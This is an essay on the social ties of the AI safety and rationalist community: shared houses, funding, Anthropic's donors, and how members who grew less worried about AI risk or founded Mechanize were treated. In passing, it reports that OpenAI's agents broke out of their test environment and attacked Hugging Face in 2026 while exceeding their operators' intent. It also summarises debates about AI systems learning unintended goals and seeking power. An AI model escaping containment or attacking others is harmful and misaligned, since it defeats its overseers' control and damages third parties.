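Members of the safety community often meet online and later share group houses, Marantz reports, and some raise and teach their children together. Residents of one house on the border of Berkeley and Oakland used shared online channels to plan food shopping, homeschooling and a weekly game of Dungeons & Dragons. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts in 2014 as an offshoot of MIRI, had lived in a series of such houses. By 2024 she lived alone, though many of her friends did not. Two of AI Impacts' early employees were among its founders' six housemates.

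People in the Bay Area commonly share houses for the sake of their careers. Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, an article on San Francisco group houses in general, describes residents who hope that living together will have compounding effects on their professional and social lives. Very high rents are another reason to share. The safety community is unusual because its housemates may also share a funder and a belief about how the world could end.

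For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025, the rationalist Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the community's fringes. Brennan reported finding it hard to get any distance from the subject, as the interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. The most extreme overlap in that account was at Leverage Research, a research organisation whose staff lived together and typically socialised and dated within the group. It arranged their meals and transport and handled their post. Some of them felt helpless in the wider world after they left.

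Brennan calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional", and it would be unfair to treat Leverage as typical. But people who worked for organisations that were out of favour ended up justifying or apologising for their employer at parties while others made small talk, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch without anyone having to exclude them. Although the problem was their employer's reputation and not their views on AI, a guest who has just published an essay against a pause could easily have the same experience.

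### A shared office and a shared garden

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. It spent about $70,000 a month on rent and $35,000 on food and drink, and its staff estimated that 500 to 600 people, including guests, used the office. Three organisations, including AI Impacts, had their main office there.

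The staff invited people whose work they respected and people in good standing in the effective altruist network. Good standing could come from widely read research, or from major grants from Open Philanthropy or FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. One of the organisers wrote that in the final year good standing had dominated many of the choices. People's reputations with funders therefore helped determine where they ate lunch and whom they sat beside.

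In January 2023 a colleague of Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, announced that the office would close by the end of March. Habryka had made the decision, and the announcement quoted his reasons. He had built the office on the assumption that the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and afterwards he trusted the community much less. He now thought the risk that helping it grow would harm the world was too high to justify the money and effort. He was especially troubled that its ideas and members had played a substantial part in founding the leading AI laboratories. The colleague added that running two sites was a drain and that an office leaves little room for experiment. He also complained that many newcomers seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people more than they wanted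 to do good.

Habryka also admitted that he had given in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the office, which he called probably a terrible mistake. Many alignment researchers had told him that they thought better away from Berkeley, though he wasn't sure their work bore this out. Several influential people had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts, including some arguing that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously, and none of them had first posted a reply to the arguments. These are his impressions, and he suspected that part of his gloom came from feeling alienated as his social world grew more professional. But he was in a better position than most to see such requests because he ran the forum.

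Habryka had publicly lost faith in much of his community, yet he kept his job and his influence. He controlled the office, so it was its users who had to find new desks. His team interviewed 16 of them about the effects and offered to introduce people to the landlord. Someone who rents a room or a desk from the community doesn't have the same security if she changes her mind.

Lightcone bought an old Berkeley inn for $16.5 million and turned it into a campus called Lighthaven. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Bankman-Fried supplied the money, according to a legal complaint cited in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). Lightcone later returned Bankman-Fried's share as part of a court settlement. The campus has five buildings according to the newspaper and seven according to Lightcone's announcement, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*.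 Lightcone rents it to all sorts of customers and charges less for projects it considers good for the world.

People gather there every Tuesday evening to read and discuss Yudkowsky's essays, and bloggers come for a conference each spring. In summer the venue hosts MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. Researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose its participants. Sonia Joseph, a researcher at McGill University and Meta who attended the programme, told The New York Times that such gatherings matter more than academia as a way into the field. A newcomer can therefore make friends, learn the work and meet a future employer in one place. Habryka refused the newspaper a tour, so its description relies on public records and people who had been inside.

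### People and money now move both ways

Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and later left for a think tank, as the funder announced in *Holden Karnofsky Is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He now works at Anthropic, the AI company that his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains the move and gives his views on safety-minded people who work at AI companies. He showed the post to both employers' communications teams before publishing it, but wrote that he spoke only for himself.

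According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice as many as registered from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

Anthropic's staff may soon become major donors too. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) put at about $3.7 billion each in January, so their pledges would total roughly $21 billion. In March, Transformer used a newer valuation of the company to put the total at nearly $38 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever donated. The actual amount will depend on the share price and on whether the founders keep their pledges.

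Karnofsky acknowledged on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of money for the kind of non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. The forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* ("Moloch" is the community's nickname for a destructive competition that no one wants) argues that effective altruists told people to work on AI safety, some of them joined AI companies and grew rich, and their money now returns to the organisations that are supposed to oversee those companies.

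METR has tried to avoid these financial ties. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies, and several other non-profits had published no policy on donations from their employees. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes it partly an insider in the community it covers.

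How this affects someone who changes their mind depends on the direction of the change. A safety researcher who concludes that Anthropic should close may have to say so to friends whose donations could one day pay her salary. One who decides that the danger is manageable and takes a job at Anthropic can keep going to the same conferences. No one has shown that these donors would punish critics, and so little of the money has been spent that it is too early to look for a pattern.

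### Nine ties

Return to Ines, the invented researcher whose estimate of the risk fell from 40% to 5%. Suppose she has nine ties inside the community: her job, her flat, her partner and six friends. Suppose also that a public change of view has a 10% chance of straining each tie, and that each turns out well or badly regardless of the others. The chance that all nine come through unharmed is 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times, or 39%. The chance that at least one is strained is therefore

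1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%.

Someone with the same opinions but only one tie to the community faces a 10% chance, even if her friends are no more tolerant than Ines's, because she has fewer friends who care about AI.

The 10% figure is invented, and close ties may be sturdier than loose ones. A partner of six years can forgive an essay that an acquaintance would not. But for Ines to be as safe as the person with one tie, the risk to each of her nine ties would have to be about 1.2%, not 10%.

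The assumption that the ties are independent is less realistic, because the same people are involved in several of them. One of her friends may work for her director, and her partner may be close to her housemates. They will all read the same essay in the same week and talk to one another about it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the community takes the essay badly, in which case each tie has a 40% chance of being strained. Otherwise, each tie has a 2.5% chance. Each tie still has a 10% chance overall. In the extreme case, either all nine ties are strained or none is.

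| | Independent ties | Partly linked ties | Completely linked ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of ties strained | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that at least one is strained | 61% | 36% | 10% |
| Chance that five or more are strained | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

The average loss is the same in every column. Linking the ties makes it more likely that none of Ines's ties are strained, but also far more likely that she loses most of what she has at once. For most people the second effect matters more, because one tie can usually help make up for the loss of another. If she lost only her job, her partner could cover the rent, and if she lost only her flat, a friend could put her up. If she lost her job, flat and partner in the same month, nobody would be left to help, and she would be worse off than if the losses had come years apart.

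By the same arithmetic, a community could frighten its members while treating few dissenters badly. In the completely linked case, nine dissenters in ten lose nothing, but everyone hears about the one who loses everything.

### What close ties are good for

Close ties can also make disagreement easier. A doubter can spend several weeks trying her argument on housemates who already know she is sincere, and they can catch embarrassing mistakes before she publishes it. At a dinner party at Grace's flat, Marantz found the guests courteous, disagreeable and surprisingly patient about reconsidering basic assumptions. One guest put p(doom) well above 80%, while Grace would commit only to somewhere between 10% and 90%, and they kept talking until midnight. But Grace also said that even 10% would be unacceptable, so the evening doesn't show how they would have treated someone who put it at 1%.

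Some houses deliberately bring together people who worry about AI and accelerationists. One is the Neighborhood, a shared living space near San Francisco's Alamo Square, where the two groups meet to argue. It also held a screening of *Oppenheimer* with a talk on the moral choices open to scientists who build dangerous things.

The support can also be practical. A former resident of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, told Brennan that he arrived depressed, lonely and out of work, and that while living there he learned to drive and got his first programming job. Joseph made a similar point about acceptance to The New York Times, giving the example of a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion and finds the rationalists. Helping people become employable also makes it easier for them to leave the community. Brennan advises keeping work, housing and therapy separate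 and having several friends who aren't rationalists. If Ines had replaced her flat and three of her friends with ties outside the community, she would have five ties inside it, and the chance of straining at least one of those would fall from 61% to 41%. However, she would also see less of the people who best understand her work.

People with close ties can also leave together. When the Amodeis quit OpenAI to start Anthropic, several colleagues went with them, so none of them had to start over among strangers. Ines could do the same only if some of her nine had also changed their minds, and she won't find out whether they have until someone brings it up.

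## What happened to safety researchers who became less worried?

In April 2025, Jaime Sevilla, who directs the forecasting group Epoch AI, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had become more sceptical of AI's risks as he learned more. He wrote that he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks. He said he had tried to be open about becoming more sceptical, but he had changed his mind often and announcing every change took time. On X the same day, he wrote that on balance he supported faster development because people would benefit earlier. He was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover, but he worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands and that people would gradually lose their say.

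Sevilla's timing was unlucky, because three of his colleagues had just left to found Mechanize and forum members were already arguing about that. One commenter wrongly reported that Sevilla was going with them, and withdrew the comment when he denied it.

Readers responded to him in ways that are easy to confuse. A counter-argument gives a reason to think a claim is false. Disapproval is a judgment of the person for believing the claim, stating it or acting on it. Exclusion takes something away, such as a job, a grant, an invitation or the ability to post. Someone who gets forty critical replies in a day may not care which kind they are. But a community that promises to follow the evidence breaks that promise if it shuts dissenters out instead of arguing with them.

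Sevilla got some blunt counterarguments. One reader called him "woefully miscalibrated" and said that if he cared about the people he loved, he should want to prevent superintelligence for at least a few years. The same reader asked why he thought a violent takeover was unlikely, a question he could answer with evidence.

Critics mostly objected to his motives. He had written that he selfishly cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that getting AI-fuelled growth in 10 years rather than 20 might make a big difference to some older relatives. A commenter replied that people were disappointed in his values, because many effective altruists regard impartial concern for everyone's welfare as central. Another compared him to a politician, who may favour his own mother at home but not when voting on a law.

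Sevilla had illustrated the trade-off with a hypothetical in which waiting 100 years would cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He said he would refuse to wait, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then, though he would seriously consider it for a hundredfold cut, to 0.15%. He did not think anyone really faced this choice. If only people alive today count, refusing makes sense, since almost none of them would live to benefit from the safer technology. But if future generations count equally and a bad outcome means extinction, refusing looks reckless. The extra 14 percentage points of risk would fall on everyone who might ever live, while only the people of one century would lose out from the delay.

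Effective altruists disagree about how much weight future people deserve. One commenter thought Sevilla would have met a milder reaction if he had simply said he was not a longtermist (someone who gives the far future great weight). The commenter also suspected that nobody would criticise a worried researcher for wanting to protect his own children. The comparison is imperfect, because a parent who tries to prevent extinction also protects other people's children, whereas Sevilla was prepared to accept more risk to them so that his own relatives could benefit. But the commenter probably had a point, because people seldom question the motives of those they agree with.

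There is less sign of exclusion. Sevilla said he would stay on as Epoch's director, and that he had passed up chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work did more good. One participant asked whether an organisation whose views had shifted should return donors' unspent money, but stressed that he was not claiming Epoch owed anyone anything. Other members thanked Sevilla for his openness, and one wrote that the same change seemed to be happening to him. The personal difficulty Sevilla mentioned was frustration at being expected to pretend that he didn't put the people closest to him first.

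Epoch's research kept its audience. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work although he disagreed with them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that has steered many effective altruists into AI safety, begins the reading list for its episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* with four sets of Epoch data. This is good evidence that safety people still trust Epoch's data, but it doesn't show what happened to Sevilla's friendships. He made his statements more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, and by his own account he changes his mind often.

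### Criticising the community's best-known pessimist

Ben Garfinkel argued for lower estimates of AI risk but did not report changing his own. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied the largest risks to humanity, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him about gaps in the classic arguments for AI risk. He was a welcome critic at that stage, and after the interview he took questions on the forum and thanked people for them.

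In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought many readers, especially newcomers, were now more frightened than the evidence justified because Yudkowsky was. That June he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject.

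Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he described a few programmers with modest computers suddenly producing an AI that improves itself and overtakes the world, whereas recent progress has needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and thought there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to mid single-digit percentages, which he still considered extremely high.

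Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, downvoted the post. He argued that people who break new ground make many bold claims, so a mixed record is "the price of entry", while cautious people look reliable because they predict little. He thought most effective altruists should move towards Yudkowsky's ideas, after allowing for his overconfidence.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that the exact probability matters a great deal for some decisions. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone does no lasting good if AI kills everyone anyway, so the value of that work is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe. The work keeps 95% of its value if *p* is 5%, half if *p* is 50%, a twentieth if *p* is 95%, and one ten-thousandth if *p* is 99.99%, a figure Shah attributed to Yudkowsky. Others in the thread thought Yudkowsky's considered estimate was nearer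 95%.

Ngo answered with a sum of his own. Take a project that pays off only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right, and suppose that Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and Ngo 10%. Halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

The project looks about twice as good as it did on Ngo's view alone, and he thought a factor of two should rarely change a decision in such an uncertain field. Shah's pandemic example was about choosing between causes, and Ngo's was about one project within AI safety, so both could be right.

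Ngo also made a complaint closer to disapproval. He wrote that advice about whom to trust affects people's status, and that Garfinkel had not been careful enough to avoid simply lowering Yudkowsky's. Another commenter was "a bit confused" that the post did not break the forum's rules and briefly considered whether someone should remove it, though nobody in that exchange did. When others objected that banning such posts would do more harm, the commenter explained that the surprise had been genuine, that the rules did not prohibit personal criticism, and that the moderators might well be right.

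Garfinkel later thanked everyone for their time and listed his mistakes. He said he had not properly supported his main claim about deference and should have explained how he chose the examples. He still thought that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He did not mention losing friends or work in the list.

Garfinkel, who posts as bmg, received favourable votes for his post, which reached 291 karma, the forum's tally of votes, and drew 194 comments. Members were still linking to it in January 2026. He went on to lead the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that the community respects, and has told forum readers about its need for donations. He also had an advantage that Ines lacks, because he worked in Oxford and probably lived with few of the people he annoyed. His estimate predates ChatGPT, so it would be a mistake to quote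 it as his view today.

### Pressure and the supply of arguments

Nuño Sempere complained more directly about pressure. In January 2023, while forecasting with a team called Samotsvety, he published an essay on why he was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%.

One of Sempere's examples concerned Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. This method tends to produce low numbers, since six steps at 80% each multiply to only 26%. Nate Soares of MIRI had objected that the method is biased. People who share his view argue that AI could go wrong in many ways, so a catastrophe doesn't require every step in one chain to happen. Sempere wanted to give both positions some weight, but he felt pressure in his circle to treat Soares's objection as decisive.

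He worried more about which arguments people write. A small, clever community had spent years developing the case for danger, and no comparable group had developed the case against. A fellow forecaster compared this to Christian theology. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so an honest newcomer who reads everything will find the defence more impressive. Neuroscientists or engineers who think AI risk is nonsense usually drop the subject instead of spending years criticising it.

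An example with invented numbers shows how far this could mislead a careful reader. Suppose there are 20 good arguments to be found on each side. Each argument for danger multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.2, and each argument against divides them by 1.2. Someone who starts at 10% and reads all 40 should finish at 10%. If researchers have found 15 of the arguments for danger and only five against, her odds rise by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and she finishes at 41% despite reasoning correctly about everything she read.

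A commenter who considers the risk extremely high gave a good reply to this. An imbalance of effort matters much less when people are looking for their thousandth argument than for their tenth, and by then the field was old. So the distortion shrinks as critics catch up. In the example, if researchers had found all 20 arguments for danger and 15 of those against, the reader would finish at 22%, which is still more than double the right answer.

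Sempere also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI is more dangerous. He suspected social causes, because taking people away from their usual surroundings makes them receptive to false ideas as well as true ones. The same commenter thought that the danger sounds so much like science fiction that people need time and company to take it seriously, and that the wider culture applies more pressure in the other direction. Both explanations predict that newcomers will become more worried, so this pattern isn't evidence for one over the other.

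Some of Sempere's distrust came from taking part in a rationality camp for young people, which the Center for Applied Rationality had helped to organise until 2019. He quoted a co-founder of the centre, who had since left and claimed that its workshops had partly aimed to lure people into a particular fear of AI. An instructor told Sempere that the camp had since separated from the centre and tried to correct such problems. The commenter had attended two of the centre's workshops, thought neither was dishonest, and wanted to hear from its early staff. These recollections conflict, and Sempere did not expect his experience to generalise.

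The researcher's essay got a friendly reception. One commenter thanked him, separated four claims that his friends might be treating as one, agreed with two of them, and praised him for resisting any pressure to say things he thought false. An 80,000 Hours staff member agreed with most of the essay and gave an estimate of about 5%. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute supported his research, though he noted that his colleagues did not necessarily share his views. He had spent a few days on the essay and foresaw that a whole community could easily spend weeks rebutting it, which can wear down a person who has to respond alone, even when the rebuttals are polite.

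### Disputes about how AI systems learn

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose disputed the theory behind high estimates of AI risk. In 2023 Pope published a long list of objections to an interview in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die. A forum member planning a similar rebuttal for effective altruists named Pope's as the model. Pope and Belrose then wrote essays together under the name "AI Optimism", arguing that engineers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, a degree of control that nobody has over a human brain. They put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

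Mechanize's founders later made a similar argument, and a forum reader's reply to them applies here too. Training changes every number in a network, but by a simple rule chosen partly by guesswork. Engineers could in principle control the network precisely, but they do not know which numbers to change.

In February 2024 Pope and Belrose criticised the "counting argument". According to this argument, many goals would make an AI behave well during training, but only a few are the ones its makers wanted, so the AI probably has a different goal. Pope and Belrose objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. For example, a network that has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs could label ten new ones in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Only one is entirely right, so counting suggests about a 0.1% chance of a perfect score. Real networks do far better, because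 training favours some solutions over others. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had defended a version of the counting argument, replied that Pope and Belrose should have counted the programs a network might learn, giving simple ones more weight, instead of every possible set of labels. Pope and Belrose wrote about machine learning, so we can't tell from their essays how dissent affected them socially.

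Alex Turner led a paper proving that the best strategies for most goals tend to involve gaining power and keeping options open, which other people cited as evidence that AI would seek power. But in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called the alignment field partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". He was worried because some of the policies that lobbyists and activists were then seeking in Washington seemed to him to rest on unsound arguments. He saw too little evidence that future language models would become an existential threat unless someone directed them to large-scale tasks, and concluded that researchers could rely more on ordinary trial and error. He still took seriously the risks of people deliberately building AI agents and handing economic decisions to machines, of governments misusing AI, and of power becoming centralised.

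Turner thanked participants at a retreat for dozens of conversations about his argument, and LessWrong's podcast of curated and popular posts included a reading of his essay. He continued to do safety research at Google DeepMind. His view dates from 2024. OpenAI's break-out in 2026 is relevant to it but doesn't settle whether he was right, because the agents went beyond what their operators intended while pursuing a task that people had given them.

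Katja Grace had made a related criticism from inside the field. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* separates meanings of "goal-directed" that the usual argument treats as one. A system that maximises a single quantity may try to control everything, but companies will pay for a system that just gets things done, and that system need not seek such control. Grace concluded that existential risk was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely. A reader who agreed that the argument had gaps suggested also listing everything that would have to go right in each hopeful scenario, and put the risk at 80%.

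Most of these critics still agreed on much with the people they criticised. Garfinkel called a risk of a few per cent extremely high, Turner listed dangers he still feared, and Grace thought the concern reasonable. In these essays, none of them called for AI to arrive sooner. Sevilla did, and people disapproved of his motives more than of the others'. One case does not establish a pattern, and the Mechanize quarrel may have added to the anger at him. But his case fits the earlier observation that members can attack the community's methods more safely than its aim.

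### Sceptics who stay on the forums

Less well-known members have no research reputation to protect them. In the 2025 discussion of Sevilla, one commenter argued that human-level AI by 2030 was very unlikely and that the movement believed in it for sociological reasons rather than because of evidence. He wrote that ten years earlier, someone who cared more about global poverty than about AI could have led a university group or represented EA in public. Now, he said, people who disagreed about AI, himself included, "have not yet been fully excluded", but some members were mean to them. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member, replied that expert opinion had moved a great deal since then, and that putting poverty first was still reasonable but now required more thought. Another participant promised the forum equivalent of a fruit basket to anyone who turned out to be right when he was wrong.

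In a later thread, still active in 2026, a member put the chance that one person or AI would dominate everyone else within ten years below 0.001%. He offered bets of up to $10,000. Someone betting on a catastrophe could not collect after one, so the sceptic has to pay first. One reader suggested taking $1,000 now and returning $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035. Ignoring interest, the borrower expects to gain from this only if he thinks the chance of disaster before then is above 50%. The sceptic kept posting as people argued with him about bacteria, human evolution and the terms of the bet.

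Votes make it harder to tell the three responses apart. A downvote can mean that an argument is bad, that a person should not have made it, or only that the reader disagrees, and enough downvotes hide a comment. Both forums now have separate votes for a comment's quality and for agreement with it, which helps if people use them as intended. An anonymous LessWrong user complained that members get a lot further on the site by promoting concern about AI than by dismissing it, and suggested showing karma only to moderators. Another user answered that nobody would hold it against a member who stayed out of the AI discussions. That is kinder than hostility, but it applies only to sceptics who keep their doubts to themselves.

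Some members had doubts for years without leaving. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a forum member wrote that until then he had, deep down, been fairly sceptical that extinction or serious loss of control could happen within a few years. During that time he had become more involved in EA and AI safety, and had found moderate accounts of the risk more convincing than Yudkowsky's. He did not mention any pressure to hide this. But admitting to past doubts carries little social risk, and members who still have doubts have less reason to write about them.

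## When safety-community members start AI companies, is it betrayal?

Jaime Sevilla only said that he wanted AI sooner, but three of his colleagues at Epoch AI founded a company to bring it about. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, whose aim is "the full automation of the economy". They expected automation to create abundance and wanted it as soon as possible. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that they called the market "absurdly large", since they estimated that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion.

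Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and helped lead it from the start. Barnett had already left when the three made their announcement, and the other two planned to stay for about another month. Epoch reposted the news and wished them luck. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and has broken with much of effective altruism, replied to Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor." Barnett later complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent member of the community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor."

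### What Mechanize has done since

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which other companies' AI agents practise. An agent might have to add a feature to a program it has never seen. Software grades the result, and training uses the grade as a reward, making the agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Welcome to the Jungle, a recruitment site, describes the method in its profile of the company. The founders started with software development, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

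According to the Chinese article *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (凤凰网, 2026), Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation in April 2026, and the next month published GBA Eval, a test that gives an agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. The article also lists the former head of GitHub and the head of the payments company Stripe among the investors.

By August Google was negotiating for the team. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup*. On 12 September 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed another Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu's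 LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Google DeepMind since August. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks and has not been confirmed as the final price.

Someone can think all this is harmful without thinking it is a betrayal. To call it a betrayal, a critic has to claim that the founders accepted the safety community's money or trust, that this gave them a duty, and that Mechanize violates it. Elmore, who used the word "traitor," must also claim that it is a fair name for someone who does that. Forum members disputed all of these claims.

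### Did they take safety money or trust?

Epoch took money from people worried about AI. One forum member put its support from Open Philanthropy at $9 million. Epoch also appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024. A reader who checked those posts found no specific reference to the safety community, but thought people could reasonably have assumed that Epoch shared some of the community's aims.

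The accusers had trouble saying what Barnett's safety funding was for. One wrote that it came from people who wanted to slow AI down. Chris Leong, another critic of Mechanize, objected that this was too loose, and the accuser changed it to people who wanted to use trends in AI's abilities to understand how to make it safer. The correction weakens the charge a good deal. Donors who wanted to slow AI down have a grievance against any former grantee who speeds it up, but those who wanted good measurements got them and can still use them.

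Barnett denied that anyone had diverted funds. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate backers, and that its founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, data or tools from their previous jobs. Leong thought the word "meaningfully" could still allow considerable use of them. Barnett found this unfair, since nobody had offered evidence and he had plainly denied the accusation. He had compared such treatment to the behaviour of a cult, and later conceded that the comparison had probably "generated more heat than light". Leong replied that he and many others had believed OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried when they should have been more suspicious, which explains his caution but isn't evidence about Barnett.

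Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay for Epoch's benchmarks. An X user quoted by Dyos saw the launch as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing to the most advanced capabilities work. Nobody in the forum discussions showed that Mechanize had used any particular piece of Epoch's work in its products.

The founders did leave with skills, a reputation and a close knowledge of where AI was heading. The accuser who had corrected himself said he would be surprised if that knowledge had played no part in Barnett's decision to start a company, and he is probably right. But a donor who pays people to study AI trends has to expect them to learn about those trends, and they can't give that knowledge back when they leave.

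Trust is harder to assess, because people disagreed about what Epoch was. One forum member listened to three podcasts featuring the people involved. In the first, Epoch's leaders placed themselves between two groups. In their view, academia had good models but didn't take AI seriously, while the safety community took AI seriously but lacked good models. In the second, a debate between Barnett and Erdil, the last hour came close to open mockery of the usual arguments for AI risk. The listener concluded that anyone who had mistaken these people for allies had only themselves to blame. That is a little harsh on donors, who may not have heard the podcasts, but the podcasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the founders hid their opinions.

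Barnett had been the most open about his views. A defender pointed out that he had been arguing against slowing AI, publicly and in great depth, for at least two and a half years. One of his reasons was that a pause would delay medical advances and so let people die who could have lived. Another was that future AIs would quite likely matter morally, so a valuable civilisation could continue even if they replaced humanity. In his view, human extinction would be a devastating tragedy but would not destroy all the value the future might hold. One reader complained that Barnett moved between this claim and milder ones, and that on its own it sounded "super-crazy and evil". Barnett answered that he did not regard extinction as anything close to fine.

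Some of his premises had more support in the community than his conclusion. In a survey of effective altruists, 22% agreed and 47% disagreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. But among those who ranked AI risk as a top priority, 37% agreed and 30% disagreed.

A public record like Barnett's makes a charge of deceit very weak. It does less to clear Besiroglu, because he helped found the organisation that asked for the money, whereas Barnett was an employee. Barnett's accuser ended up thinking that Epoch's founders had either misrepresented themselves or hired carelessly, and that Besiroglu had behaved badly, but he was no longer sure that Barnett had. The thread contains no reply from Besiroglu, and Dyos could not get an immediate comment from him. Whether he misled anyone depends on what Epoch told its donors in private,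 which the people arguing on the forum admitted they didn't know.

### Do they owe past donors anything?

Barnett thought it absurd to have to follow past donors' wishes indefinitely. They had supported an organisation that employed him, and people change jobs and change their minds. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had included nothing about slowing AI.

The most careful reply came from a commenter who thought the critics' argument required only a temporary duty. The commenter imagined a new lawyer who takes a competitive job at an environmental group called Treehuggers, which spends several years training her and helping her build a reputation. She then leaves directly for Big Timber, where she stands to make a lot of money. The commenter would consider her something of a traitor and a sellout, even if her contract never mentioned timber.

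The commenter added that governments often restrict the jobs officials can take for a while after leaving office, partly to prevent misconduct and partly because even the appearance of misconduct does damage. By that standard, Barnett's critics could point to a close fit between his old and new work without proving that he had used anything improperly, and he would then have to show that nothing was wrong.

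Yet the same commenter would "probably acquit" Barnett, and worried mainly that others would read too much into the acquittal. The lawyer's case also differs from his in some ways. Treehuggers presumably hired her because she said she cared about forests, while Barnett had often said openly that he opposed slowing AI. She works for one side against the other, whereas Sevilla says he tries to make Epoch's research useful to people whatever their views. Officials know about the restrictions before they accept the job, but Barnett's critics were working out their rule after he had left.

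Another commenter pointed out a problem with a broader rule that people must never use what they learn from an organisation against its interests. Researchers who left OpenAI over safety and used their experience there to criticise it would also have broken this rule, and the safety community mostly admires them. Limiting the rule to harmful uses would excuse the OpenAI critics, but it would then amount to little more than the claim that Mechanize is harmful. When the commenter asked Leong what the founders had misused, he answered that they were "recklessly accelerating AI".

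Some of those who disagreed with Barnett about AI defended him on this point. One saw nothing improper in what the founders had gained from Epoch's donors, and described the arrangement as a trade between parties with different but overlapping values, in which donors got research and researchers got experience. This person wanted effective altruists to be able to make such trades, and said the movement was about using evidence to do good, "not about doing good my way".

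Leong's better argument holds even if nobody broke a promise. He called Mechanize "a massive burning of the commons", meaning that its founders had used up trust that many people rely on. Forecasting groups need staff with different views to avoid biased forecasts, and worried researchers need to speak freely to those staff. Both depend on trust that a colleague who disagrees won't use what she learns to speed up AI. An Epoch employee replied that trying to prevent this was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". Leong agreed that heavier screening could do harm, which was why he wished the problem had never arisen.

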